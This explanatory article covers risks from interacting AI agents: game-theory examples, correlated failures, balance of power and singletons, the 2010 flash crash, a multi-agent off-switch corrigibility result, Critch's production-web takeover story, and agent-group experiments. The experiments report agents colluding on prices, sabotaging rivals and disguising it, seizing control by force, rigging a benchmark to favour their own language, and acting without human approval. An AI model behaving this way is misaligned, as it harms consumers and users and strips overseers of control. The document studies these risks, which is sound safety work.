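# Unintended failures among interacting AI agents, and whether a balance of power among them can last

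## What do systemic failure and balance of power mean for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps. If someone asks for a cheap flight, a chatbot gives advice, while an agent opens the airline's site, compares fares, fills in the form and pays. When many agents act in the same markets and on the same networks, the result depends on all of them together, which raises two questions. How can a group of agents cause harm that none of them intends? And if several powerful AI systems exist side by side, will they keep one another in check, or will one end up ruling the rest?

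In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reserve the word "agent" for "more autonomous, self-sufficient, and goal-directed systems", but acknowledge that the line between agents and other software is not always clear. They use "principal" for the person, group or other entity an agent acts for.

In February 2025, groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare, though some already traded million-dollar assets or recommended actions to military commanders. Many ordinary people have since acquired agents. On September 8, 2026, Meta released Muse, a personal agent that Meta says "actually does the work" (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). By October 21, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set one up, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A quarter of them use it daily, mostly for shopping,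 and the average purchase is over $200.

For now these agents mostly use websites designed for people. To change that, Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and other partners on the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how a shopper's agent should deal with a shop's agent. Some businesses are less keen on agents. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes services preparing for large numbers of agents persistently trying to get the same tickets and goods, and the restaurant-booking service Resy threatens to delete the accounts of people who use automated agents.

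However, a balance of power among ten million agents depends mostly on how many separate actors control them. Meta builds all the Muse agents, and as Osmonbekov points out, shoppers who delegate their browsing to Muse give the company more influence over which sellers they find.

### Two agents at a ticket site

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, concisely shows how sensible agents can produce a bad result. A game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A payoff is a number for how good a result is for one party. The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. The same game can be illustrated with tickets.

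Suppose two agents, A and B, are each buying concert tickets for a different user from the same site. Each can wait its turn or flood the site with requests to get ahead. If both wait, both get decent seats. If only one floods the site, it gets the best seats and the other gets nothing. If both flood it, the site becomes very slow and both get poor seats. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

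| | B waits | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A floods** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 5 by flooding. If B floods, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by flooding. A does better by flooding whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both flood and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting.

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Both agents flooding is an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to waiting would drop from 1 to 0. Both waiting is not, because either agent could go from 3 to 5 by flooding. One agent flooding while the other waits is not an equilibrium either, because the waiting agent could go from 0 to 1 by flooding too. So the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it is the only one of the four outcomes where switching to another would make both agents better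 off. Hammond and colleagues call it "conflict" when parties whose goals partly differ reach an outcome that could be better for some party without being worse for any other, even if nobody fights.

Equilibria are not always bad, and a game can have more than one. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. The danger is that two drivers will follow different conventions.

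Neither ticket agent made a mistake, and a cleverer pair would do no better under the same rules. The result depends heavily on those rules, under which each agent chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and can't make a binding promise. If the agents met at the same site every week, flooding today might hurt an agent next week. If they could sign an enforceable deal, both would sign it, because each would get 3 instead of 1. They would then be a coalition, a group of agents that act together against, or without, the others. A coalition can serve its members very well and still harm outsiders, as when the agents of rival shops agree to keep prices high.

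### Harm that nobody aims at

If ten thousand agents use the ticket site and crash it, nobody gets a seat, including people who have no agent. This is a systemic failure, a harmful outcome that a group of interacting agents produces but no single agent aims at. If a scalper had sent the agents to bring the site down, the crash would be an ordinary attack.

Agents can foresee a systemic failure without aiming at it. Both agents in the two-player game could work out beforehand that they would finish with 1 each, but they flood anyway because neither can change that result alone. Better forecasting by the agents may therefore do little to prevent a systemic failure.

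It also doesn't help much that every agent serves its own principal faithfully. Most AI safety research concerns a single system, including how to align it, or make it pursue what people intend. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents aligned with different people can still come into conflict if those people's interests diverge. The ticket agents, for example, did exactly what their users wanted. Alignment can still matter a great deal here, because an agent whose user also cared about other fans would have different payoffs, and so would be playing a different game.

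The ticket agents' incentives were enough to make them fail as a group, but some group failures have a simpler cause. A correlated failure occurs when many agents make the same mistake at once because they share a model, data or situation. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* describes why a supervisor may miss it. If every agent runs on the same model, one odd input can lead all of them to the same wrong answer with high confidence, and to the supervisor it looks as though several agents have checked the work and agreed.

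### Balance, and two meanings of "stable"

A balance of power is a distribution of power in which no agent or coalition is both able and willing to eliminate or subdue the rest. Suppose three AI systems have strengths of 4, 3 and 3, and that the stronger side always wins a fight, which is a crude simplification. No system can beat the other two together, but any two can beat the third. Whether the three are in balance therefore depends on what they want and fear as well as on how strong they are.

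People who ask whether such a balance is stable may mean either of two things:

- **No actor is eliminated.** Shares of power may rise and fall, but everyone who was there at the start is still there.
- **Nobody's share changes.** Each actor keeps the portion of power it began with.

Fixed shares guarantee survival, because an actor that disappears has a share of zero, but all the actors can survive while their shares change. If their strengths drift from 4, 3 and 3 to 5, 3 and 2, the balance has been stable in the sense of survival but unstable in the sense of shares. An actor losing share might accept this or regard it as a slow defeat. It has some reason to worry, because if the drift continues to 6, 2 and 2, the leader will be stronger than the other two combined.

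At that point the leader has a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate all rivals combined. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains that this depends on the holder's situation, so a technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. A state with enough nuclear missiles can ruin its rivals without being able to govern them or survive their retaliation.

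Even with hindsight, people disagree about who has had such an advantage. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States may have had one just after building the first atom bombs. Another doubted it, arguing that the Soviet Union had survived losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few more cities would hardly have crippled it. If this is still unsettled for 1945, despite the historical evidence, the rivals of a leading AI system may find it hard to tell in real time how close the leader is to such an advantage.

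A system can also have a decisive advantage without using it. Under the definition of balance above, three systems with strengths of 6, 2 and 2 remain in balance as long as the leader does not aim to subdue the others, but only the leader's restraint then protects the two weaker systems.

### One power or several

Writers on AI sort long-run futures by how many powers remain. In a unipolar outcome, one AI system or group controls the future, while in a multipolar outcome, several share control. A multipolar outcome may be neither peaceful nor balanced, as when three systems are at war with one another.

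The multipolar half covers very different worlds. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren, 2026) distinguishes an "AI-oligopoly", in which a few AI systems compete in a "semi-stable equilibrium", from a world of almost countless AIs that live in either an organised market society or a harsh struggle for subsistence. These are the ends of a scale. A few rivals can watch and respond to each other individually, but this becomes much harder with millions of AIs, and no single one of them may matter much to the outcome.

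The unipolar half is also broader than it sounds. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2006) defines a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify. Many agents within a singleton might still pursue separate goals, as citizens do in a liberal democracy. A singleton could even arise from a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. So if several AI systems signed a treaty that none of them could break, an observer might reasonably call the result multipolar, because there are still several systems, or a singleton, because one set of rules now governs everything.

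### Where the two questions come from

Bostrom thought in 2006 that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not end up under a singleton. One way this could happen was through a breakthrough in AI that gave its holder a decisive lead, which the holder could then use to stop others from catching up. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considered what would happen if several superintelligent systems remained after the first breakthrough. This multipolar world might still become unipolar, because a second technological leap could give one system a decisive advantage, or the systems might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races.

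The worry about group failure has a separate origin. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) told stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine is the cause. He blamed competitive pressure that persists no matter which companies or systems are involved. Hammond and colleagues, a group of more than forty researchers from universities, AI companies and research institutes, later drew up a broad taxonomy of multi-agent risks, with examples smaller in scale than extinction.

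Research on the balance of power has mostly been about who will win, and research on systemic failure about what can go wrong without anyone intending it. The two subjects meet because a balance of power is itself a product of interaction, and no single actor keeps it in place. It lasts as long as the choices each actor makes for its own reasons, about how much to arm, whom to trade with and whom to trust, happen to leave no actor both able and willing to subdue the rest.

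The same four payoffs describe an arms race if "wait" becomes "hold back" and "flood" becomes "build up arms". Each of two rival systems builds up whatever the other does, and both finish with 1 instead of 3. The balance of power survives this, but it ends if the build-up works faster for one side than for the other, or leaves both so wary of attack that a false alarm starts a war. This can happen even though each side built up only to be safe.

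Removing the rivalry would remove this danger, and Bostrom lists the avoidance of arms races among the main advantages of a singleton. The drawback is that "if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad". A badly run state today may lose ground to better-run ones, its people may emigrate, and its neighbours may intervene. A bad singleton would face none of these checks because it would have no neighbours. This is a large part of the appeal of having many AI systems check one another, but it depends on the systems not all going wrong together. Five rival powers that run copies of one model could share a flaw, and an error that disabled or misled one of them might do the same to the other four at once.

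## How can a group of agents fail when each does its own task?

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by how much the agents' goals agree and whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. For example, two self-driving cars may both try to let an ambulance through, but one pulls left and the other pulls right. Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on US driving conventions and another on Indian ones, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Conflict is failure among agents whose goals partly differ, like the two ticket agents. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, such as price-fixing.

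Miscoordination should become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because they arise from the agents' own goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively.

Hammond and colleagues then list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures.

| Risk factor | How it contributes |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents hold private information, which makes bluffing and misunderstanding possible |
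| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or connections changes how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training, or people's choice of which agents to use, favours bad behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another in feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents miss a good deal because they can't rely on each other's promises |
| Emergent agency | Harmless systems combine into something with new goals or abilities |
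| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents give attackers new methods and new targets |

The factors overlap, and the list may not be complete. Several of them involve what *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of a whole system that nobody could deduce by studying each part separately. In many cases, simple arithmetic explains the behaviour once someone looks at the agents together.

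### Shared mistakes

Suppose 30 agents check every payment at a bank. Each approves 5% of fraudulent payments, and a payment goes through if at least half the agents approve it. How often does a fraudulent payment go through?

If 30 agents each have a 5% chance of erring, and they err independently, the chance that at least 15 err at once is about 2.3 in a trillion. The chance that one particular set of 15 agents errs while the other 15 do not is 0.05¹⁵ × 0.95¹⁵, and there are about 155 million ways to choose 15 agents out of 30. Multiplying these gives 2.2 in a trillion, and the cases with 16 or more errors add the rest. But if all 30 agents run on one model and the same inputs make every copy err, the chance is 5%.

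Testing agents one at a time would not distinguish these two groups, because every agent in both has a 5% error rate. The average number of errors per fraudulent payment is also the same, at 1.5. Adding agents helps only the group whose errors are independent. In that group, the chance that at least half the agents err is 0.7% with three agents and almost zero with 30. When the errors share a cause, the chance is 5% for any number of agents.

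Most real groups probably lie in between. Suppose 1% of fraudulent payments contain something that fools every copy of the model, and on the rest the agents err independently about 4% of the time. Each agent still errs 5% of the time overall, but the chance that half or more err together is now about 1%, roughly four billion times higher than with full independence. Practically all of that risk comes from the payments that fool every copy, though they cause only about a fifth of each agent's errors.

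Many companies use one language model to judge the output of another. Gradient Institute points out that this safeguard relies on the two making errors independently. Using different models is an obvious way to reduce shared errors, but it could also make coordination harder. Hammond and colleagues suggest that systems derived from the same base model may find it easier to reason about one another, which would help them coordinate.

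### Feedback loops and the flash crash of 2010

Agents that follow quite different rules can also fail together if each one's output is another's input. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, mostly within minutes, and then regained much of the loss. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings that September (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). The economist Donald Marron quotes the main passage in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010).

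At 2:32 p.m., with prices already swinging and buyers getting scarce, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. It was selling the contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

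High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a net holding of about 3,300. These firms don't usually hold more than three or four thousand, so between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000. At the same time they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over 33% of the total volume. They bought almost as many as they sold, so their trading absorbed very little of the fund's selling. But the fund's algorithm still counted these trades as volume. Since it aimed to sell 9% of the volume, another 140,000 contracts of trading would lead it to sell about 12,600 more.

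A simplified example shows when such a loop keeps growing. Suppose each contract the algorithm sells leads to five trades in total, as buyers resell it. An extra 1,000 trades in one minute would make the algorithm sell 90 more contracts in the next, which would lead to 450 trades, then about 200 in the minute after that, and the disturbance would die out. If each contract leads to 12 trades instead, 1,000 extra trades become 1,080, then 1,166, and so on. The disturbance grows whenever each contract leads to more than about 11 trades. The same rule could therefore work well on a calm day but badly on a day when buyers quickly resell what they have bought.

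The algorithm finished in 20 minutes. The same company had earlier needed more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, using both manual trading and algorithms that factored in price and time as well as volume. The selling pressure also spread from the E-Mini market to the stock market, because traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap contracts and sold the corresponding shares.

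In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail financial advisers blamed the May 6 crash mainly on overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records that cites the survey, finds instead that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. It also finds that they behaved that day as they had on the three days before, keeping small holdings and trading in high volume. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

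That seems right about intentions, but it may understate the fund's responsibility. The fund's earlier sale suggests that a rule with a limit on price or speed would have done much less damage, so the fund alone could probably have prevented the worst of the crash. Some explanations also include deliberate market manipulation, so part of the crash may have been an attack. The programs involved were far simpler than today's AI agents. More capable ones might notice that volume was no longer a good guide to demand, but they could also react to each other in ways no one had tested.

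### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Many plans for AI safety rely on agents that let people stop or change them. Researchers call such agents corrigible. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of corrigible agents is not necessarily corrigible.

They build on a game with one agent, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. The agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It is unsure how much good its action would do. The agent and the person both receive the action's true value if it goes ahead, and 0 if it doesn't. A person who never errs would approve good actions and block bad ones, so the agent would lose nothing by waiting. If the person sometimes errs, the agent will wait only when it is unsure enough of its own judgement.

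Suppose the agent's belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ, the value it expects, and standard deviation σ, which measures how unsure the agent is. Let β measure how error-prone the person is. The agent waits if μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, acts if μ is above that range, and switches itself off if μ is below it. If σ and β both equal 1, the range is −0.5 to 0.5.

Now suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign for the same firm, and one marketing manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they split a single budget, 40% to campaign 1 and 60% to campaign 2. In each cell below, agent 1's expected payoff comes first.

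| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, each agent slightly prefers waiting (0.49) to acting (0.48), so each is corrigible on its own. But when both are on and agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by acting (0.41) than by waiting (0.39). Once agent 1 acts, agent 2 also does better by acting (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Both acting is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random. Agent 1 then expects −0.10 and agent 2 expects 0.10, though each could have expected about 0.4 if both had waited. An agent acts because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

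This has the same structure as the ticket game, except that these two agents work for one firm and will receive the same payoff. They disagree only about which campaign is good.

The 0.48 in this example is close to the limit of 0.5, but the problem also arises in less marginal cases. If agent 2 is going to act anyway, agent 1's decision depends only on the difference that its own launch would make, which is 0.4 times the gap between what the two campaigns would earn. Agent 1 is more confident about this difference than about its campaign alone. Applying the same limit to this difference for each agent shows that both acting is an equilibrium whenever each expects its own campaign to earn more than 0.3 and the other's to lose as much, though there are sometimes other equilibria.

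The problem disappears if the payoffs of the two actions add up. The other agent's contribution is then the same whether an agent acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels out of the comparison. Agrawal and colleagues show that in this case a group of any size is corrigible if every member is. But exact addition is a special case. If running both actions brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action and expects the other agent to act compares 0.55 with the limit of 0.5, so it stops waiting.

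The proof of failure covers two agents and one overseer, who knows the true payoffs but chooses with some random error. The agents know each other's beliefs, move at the same time and cannot communicate. Real agents can often send each other messages, and Agrawal and colleagues accept that communication or taking turns could help or hurt. The result shows that agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together, but it gives little indication of how often this happens in practice.

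When agents have separate owners, the outcome can depend on trust. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each nation gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria. A system does better to wait if it puts the chance of the other acting below two in three, so mutual suspicion could be enough to make both systems act without human approval.

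### Competition that continues whoever competes

Changing one fund's algorithm might have prevented the flash crash. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch discusses failures that such a change would not prevent. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out its steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Changing the whole group's mind may even be an easier way to keep one member away from the restaurant than changing only that person's mind.

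The main story in the post is about a "production web". Researchers publish a new algorithm that combines language and planning, and competing technology companies turn it into software that helps managers. The software soon does most of the managers' work. Nearly all companies adopt it, because those that don't fall behind. The most automated ones, in fields such as construction, materials and utilities, start trading mainly with one another, until together they can operate without outside input. One of them develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

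For a while people do well, because goods and services are plentiful and very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to purely digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Legal cases are hard to bring, since competition law focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting bargains. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. Production then gradually uses up or destroys arable land, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer live.

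Critch retells the story with different agents in the main roles. In one version, engineering is automated before management. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter countries either relax their rules or lose significance. The ending is the same each time, because companies are under the same pressure to produce faster. Critch infers that aligning or shutting down particular systems may not be enough, and that reducing the competitive pressure would also help.

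The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that a company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could. But it would then use the proceeds for its shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. Competition explains why companies produce a lot, but not what they do with the results. He also asked why an aligned AI chief executive wouldn't warn the board if disaster was approaching.

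Christiano also thought that caring about people would cost a company very little. He estimated that if one group reinvested 95% of its income and spent the rest on human needs, while everyone else reinvested 99%, the group's share of the world would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income reinvested, the loss is smaller, just under a third.

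Critch replied that the board would already have given up the meeting. In this scenario, the AI chief executive checks in with the board regularly at first. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to stop checking in, perhaps after the AI has warned that its decisions will drift from what the board wants. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they can't agree on a deal. Each small concession makes sense given what rivals are doing, but together the concessions leave people without control. In this 2021 discussion, Critch put the chance of human extinction through such a race between cultures at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at no more than about 3%. Another participant doubted that the race would get that far, because a handful of governments would be able to stop it and honest AI advisers would give them reason to.

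Some of this dispute is about the word "aligned". Christiano said a system is a standard example of misalignment if it keeps its board content from day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. The story supports this reading, since it describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of early training. But calling the drift misalignment does not explain why boards would permit it. That depends on how much a company gives up by keeping its AI faithful to people. Christiano thinks it gives up very little once alignment is solved, while Critch thinks it gives up enough to lose to its competitors.

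The amount of growth a company loses to checks matters a great deal. A company that loses 1% a year relative to its rivals takes about 70 years to fall to half their size, which leaves plenty of time for a treaty. If the rivals double every year and human checks hold the company to 50% growth, it falls to half their size in less than two and a half years. Checks that require people will probably slow companies more as AI gets faster, which favours Critch. If companies could trust AI systems to do the checking, the slowdown could stay small and Christiano's objection would largely succeed, but that trust depends on solving alignment first.

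## What have groups of AI agents done in experiments and in use?

Critch and Christiano's arguments concern imagined companies, and the off-switch result is a proof about two idealised agents. Researchers have also put groups of real agents together and measured what they did. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a broad set of these experiments with several generations of Claude models.

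Some groups did well. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Running on the model Mythos Preview, they found 266. Agents that worked alone, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 while processing about a quarter as much text. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the code assigned to the lone agents, and within that code the two methods were about equally efficient. Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary because only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, but those 12 are more than half of the 21 that the lone agents found.

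If one of these agents missed a flaw, the others could carry on. Building something together is harder. When Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to make a computer game in 12 hours, agents running the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 wrote hundreds of changes that clashed and never got into the game. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this, mostly by each keeping to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of their changes accepted, but the games were bad with every model.

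### Copies that choose alike

In an early version of the game project, 30 agents running on one model started at the same moment. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work on the code, named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

Duplicate names are easy to fix, but agents on the same model can act just as alike when they compete for something scarce. In a setup close to the ticket game, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to coordinate. The agents soon wrote programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000.

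The ticket agents chose once and couldn't talk. Anthropic also ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could message each other, which ought to make cooperation easier. But the agents all settled on the same strategy and all defected in the same round, so their overall rewards collapsed.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Those agents probably matched because they started out alike. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used a naming game to show that agents can also converge when they start out making different choices. In each round, two agents drawn at random from a group of 24 each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent sees only its own last five rounds, and its instructions don't mention a wider group.

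Most early rounds failed, but with three of the four models tested, the whole group was using the same letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

Some letters won far more often than others, although all ten work equally well. This happened even with models whose agents showed no preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues looked for the cause in a simpler game with two letters, M and Q. After a match, agents repeated their letter 99.4% of the time, and after a mismatch they switched 97.3% of the time. Neither letter had an advantage until the third round. After two mismatches in one order, agents chose M 85% of the time. When the same history had M and Q swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time. M therefore produced more matches, which led agents to use it more, until all of them did.

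A test of one agent making one choice would have missed this bias. Agrawal and colleagues proved a similar result about corrigibility, but this effect appeared in ordinary language models playing a very simple game.

Ashery and colleagues then added a few agents that always used the other letter. Once this committed minority was large enough, the rest of the group switched to its letter. Overturning a favoured letter took a larger minority than overturning an unfavoured one. So a few committed agents, or someone who controls them, might change the rules a much larger group follows.

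How large can a group get and still agree? De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, showed each agent what all the others currently favoured out of two arbitrary options and asked it to choose again. Let m be one option's lead, meaning the share of agents for it minus the share against. On nearly every model, the chance that an agent picked that option was close to

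P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. The number β, which they call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents favour option A, so m is 0.2. If β is 1, the next agent picks A about 60% of the time, which is the share A already has, so the majority doesn't grow. If β is 3, the agent picks A about 77% of the time, so A's lead grows. For all the agents to agree within a reasonable time, β must exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size. That is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000, so a β of 3 is enough for the smaller group but not for the larger one.

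For most models, the force also weakened as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that the largest group that could reliably agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold for agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. They compare these group sizes with a limit of about 200 for informal human groups.

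It is unclear why the force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception, since agents recognise a strong majority in a list of any length but have trouble spotting a slight one in a long list. But De Marzo and colleagues found that the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks however long the list was, which suggests that something about the social setting matters too.

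The models in this experiment are all old by now, and the agents had no memory and no reward. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo's warning that individually aligned agents could still settle into a misaligned state together, purely by conforming. The experiment makes this plausible, but the agents had no right answer to find, so it can't show that agents follow a wrong majority.

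### When the majority is wrong

Anthropic tested this more directly by having groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two job applicants, and then vote for one. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option. Each agent also knew something the others did not, and these private facts were enough to show that the other option was better.

Groups running on Mythos 5 voted for the better option in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups on the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could handle the reasoning. Anthropic compares the result with research showing that people's discussions also tend to focus on what everyone already knows.

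In another experiment, an agent had to choose between options such as two routes, using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, agents on Mythos 5 stayed right about 85% of the time, while those on the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent that trusted its colleagues more would do better in the hiring test but worse in this one, so agents need to judge which colleagues to believe. Mythos 5 did best in both tests.

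### Rival sellers and rival programmers

The four agents in the hiring test had the same goal, but Anthropic also tested agents with competing goals. Between three and eight agents sold goods that cost each seller the same, and each tried to maximise its own profit. A seller in this kind of market can normally win customers by charging slightly less than its rivals, which pushes prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

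Anthropic then removed every direct channel between the agents. They could still see one another's prices on a public board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the evidence is weaker, because fierce competition can also lead sellers to charge identical prices, though those would be close to cost. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how far above cost the matched prices stayed.

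In one experiment, Anthropic gave three agents incompatible orders. It based the experiment on something it had seen in real use. All three agents ran on the same model, and each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript. They shared a machine, and at first none knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

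On every model, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own work and sabotaged their rivals' work more and more aggressively, and some disguised what they were doing. Nobody had asked them to do this, and each had an ordinary programming job. The harm came from giving all three jobs to agents that kept going when they met resistance.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

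- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one gave up.
- **Truce:** all three agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter.
- **Not settled:** they were still fighting when time ran out.

Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents worked out that the others were following conflicting orders and meant no harm. They apologised in notes (one agent on Opus 4.8 wrote "I behaved badly"), removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in.

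Despite the truces, stronger models were not always gentler. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and then gave the other two their access back. Until then, it had something like a decisive strategic advantage within the experiment, and the others recovered only because it chose restraint. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

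In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the performance of each language's version of the program and let the winner take over. The agent working in Rust privately expected Rust to win, and looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other agents conceded gracefully.

This was a much better ending than sabotage. But the losing agents abandoned what their users had asked for, under rules the agents had made up themselves. When agents settle disputes among themselves, their users can lose their say in the result. An agent that asks its user before conceding would be safer, though slower.

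### One agent each, or one for everybody

Users are much more likely to want slightly different things from something they share than to give three agents flatly contradictory orders for one program. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five recent models in 77 scenarios of the more common kind. They compared a single coordinator that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could message each other.

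| What the users share | One agent for everyone | One agent per user | What helped the teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% of the best possible value | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | 92% of the best possible value | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| A fully booked clinic | 84% of urgent cases handled | 71% | Firmer instructions about booking |
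| A group food order or trip | Kept one user's special request about twice as often as teams did | About half as often as the coordinator | No checkout until the agent has read its messages |

In the first setting, researchers had more jobs than their budget could pay for, so someone had to decide which mattered most, but in the teams often nobody did. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% on Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a lead agent improved the results at every team size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

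Having a lead agent barely helped teams with group food orders and bookings. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5 teams that had failed, 46% succeeded without any change, and 47% succeeded when only a lead could place the order. The main problem was that agents ordered too early, which a lead can also do. In at least 94% of completed team runs, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view in only 47% to 67% of runs. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

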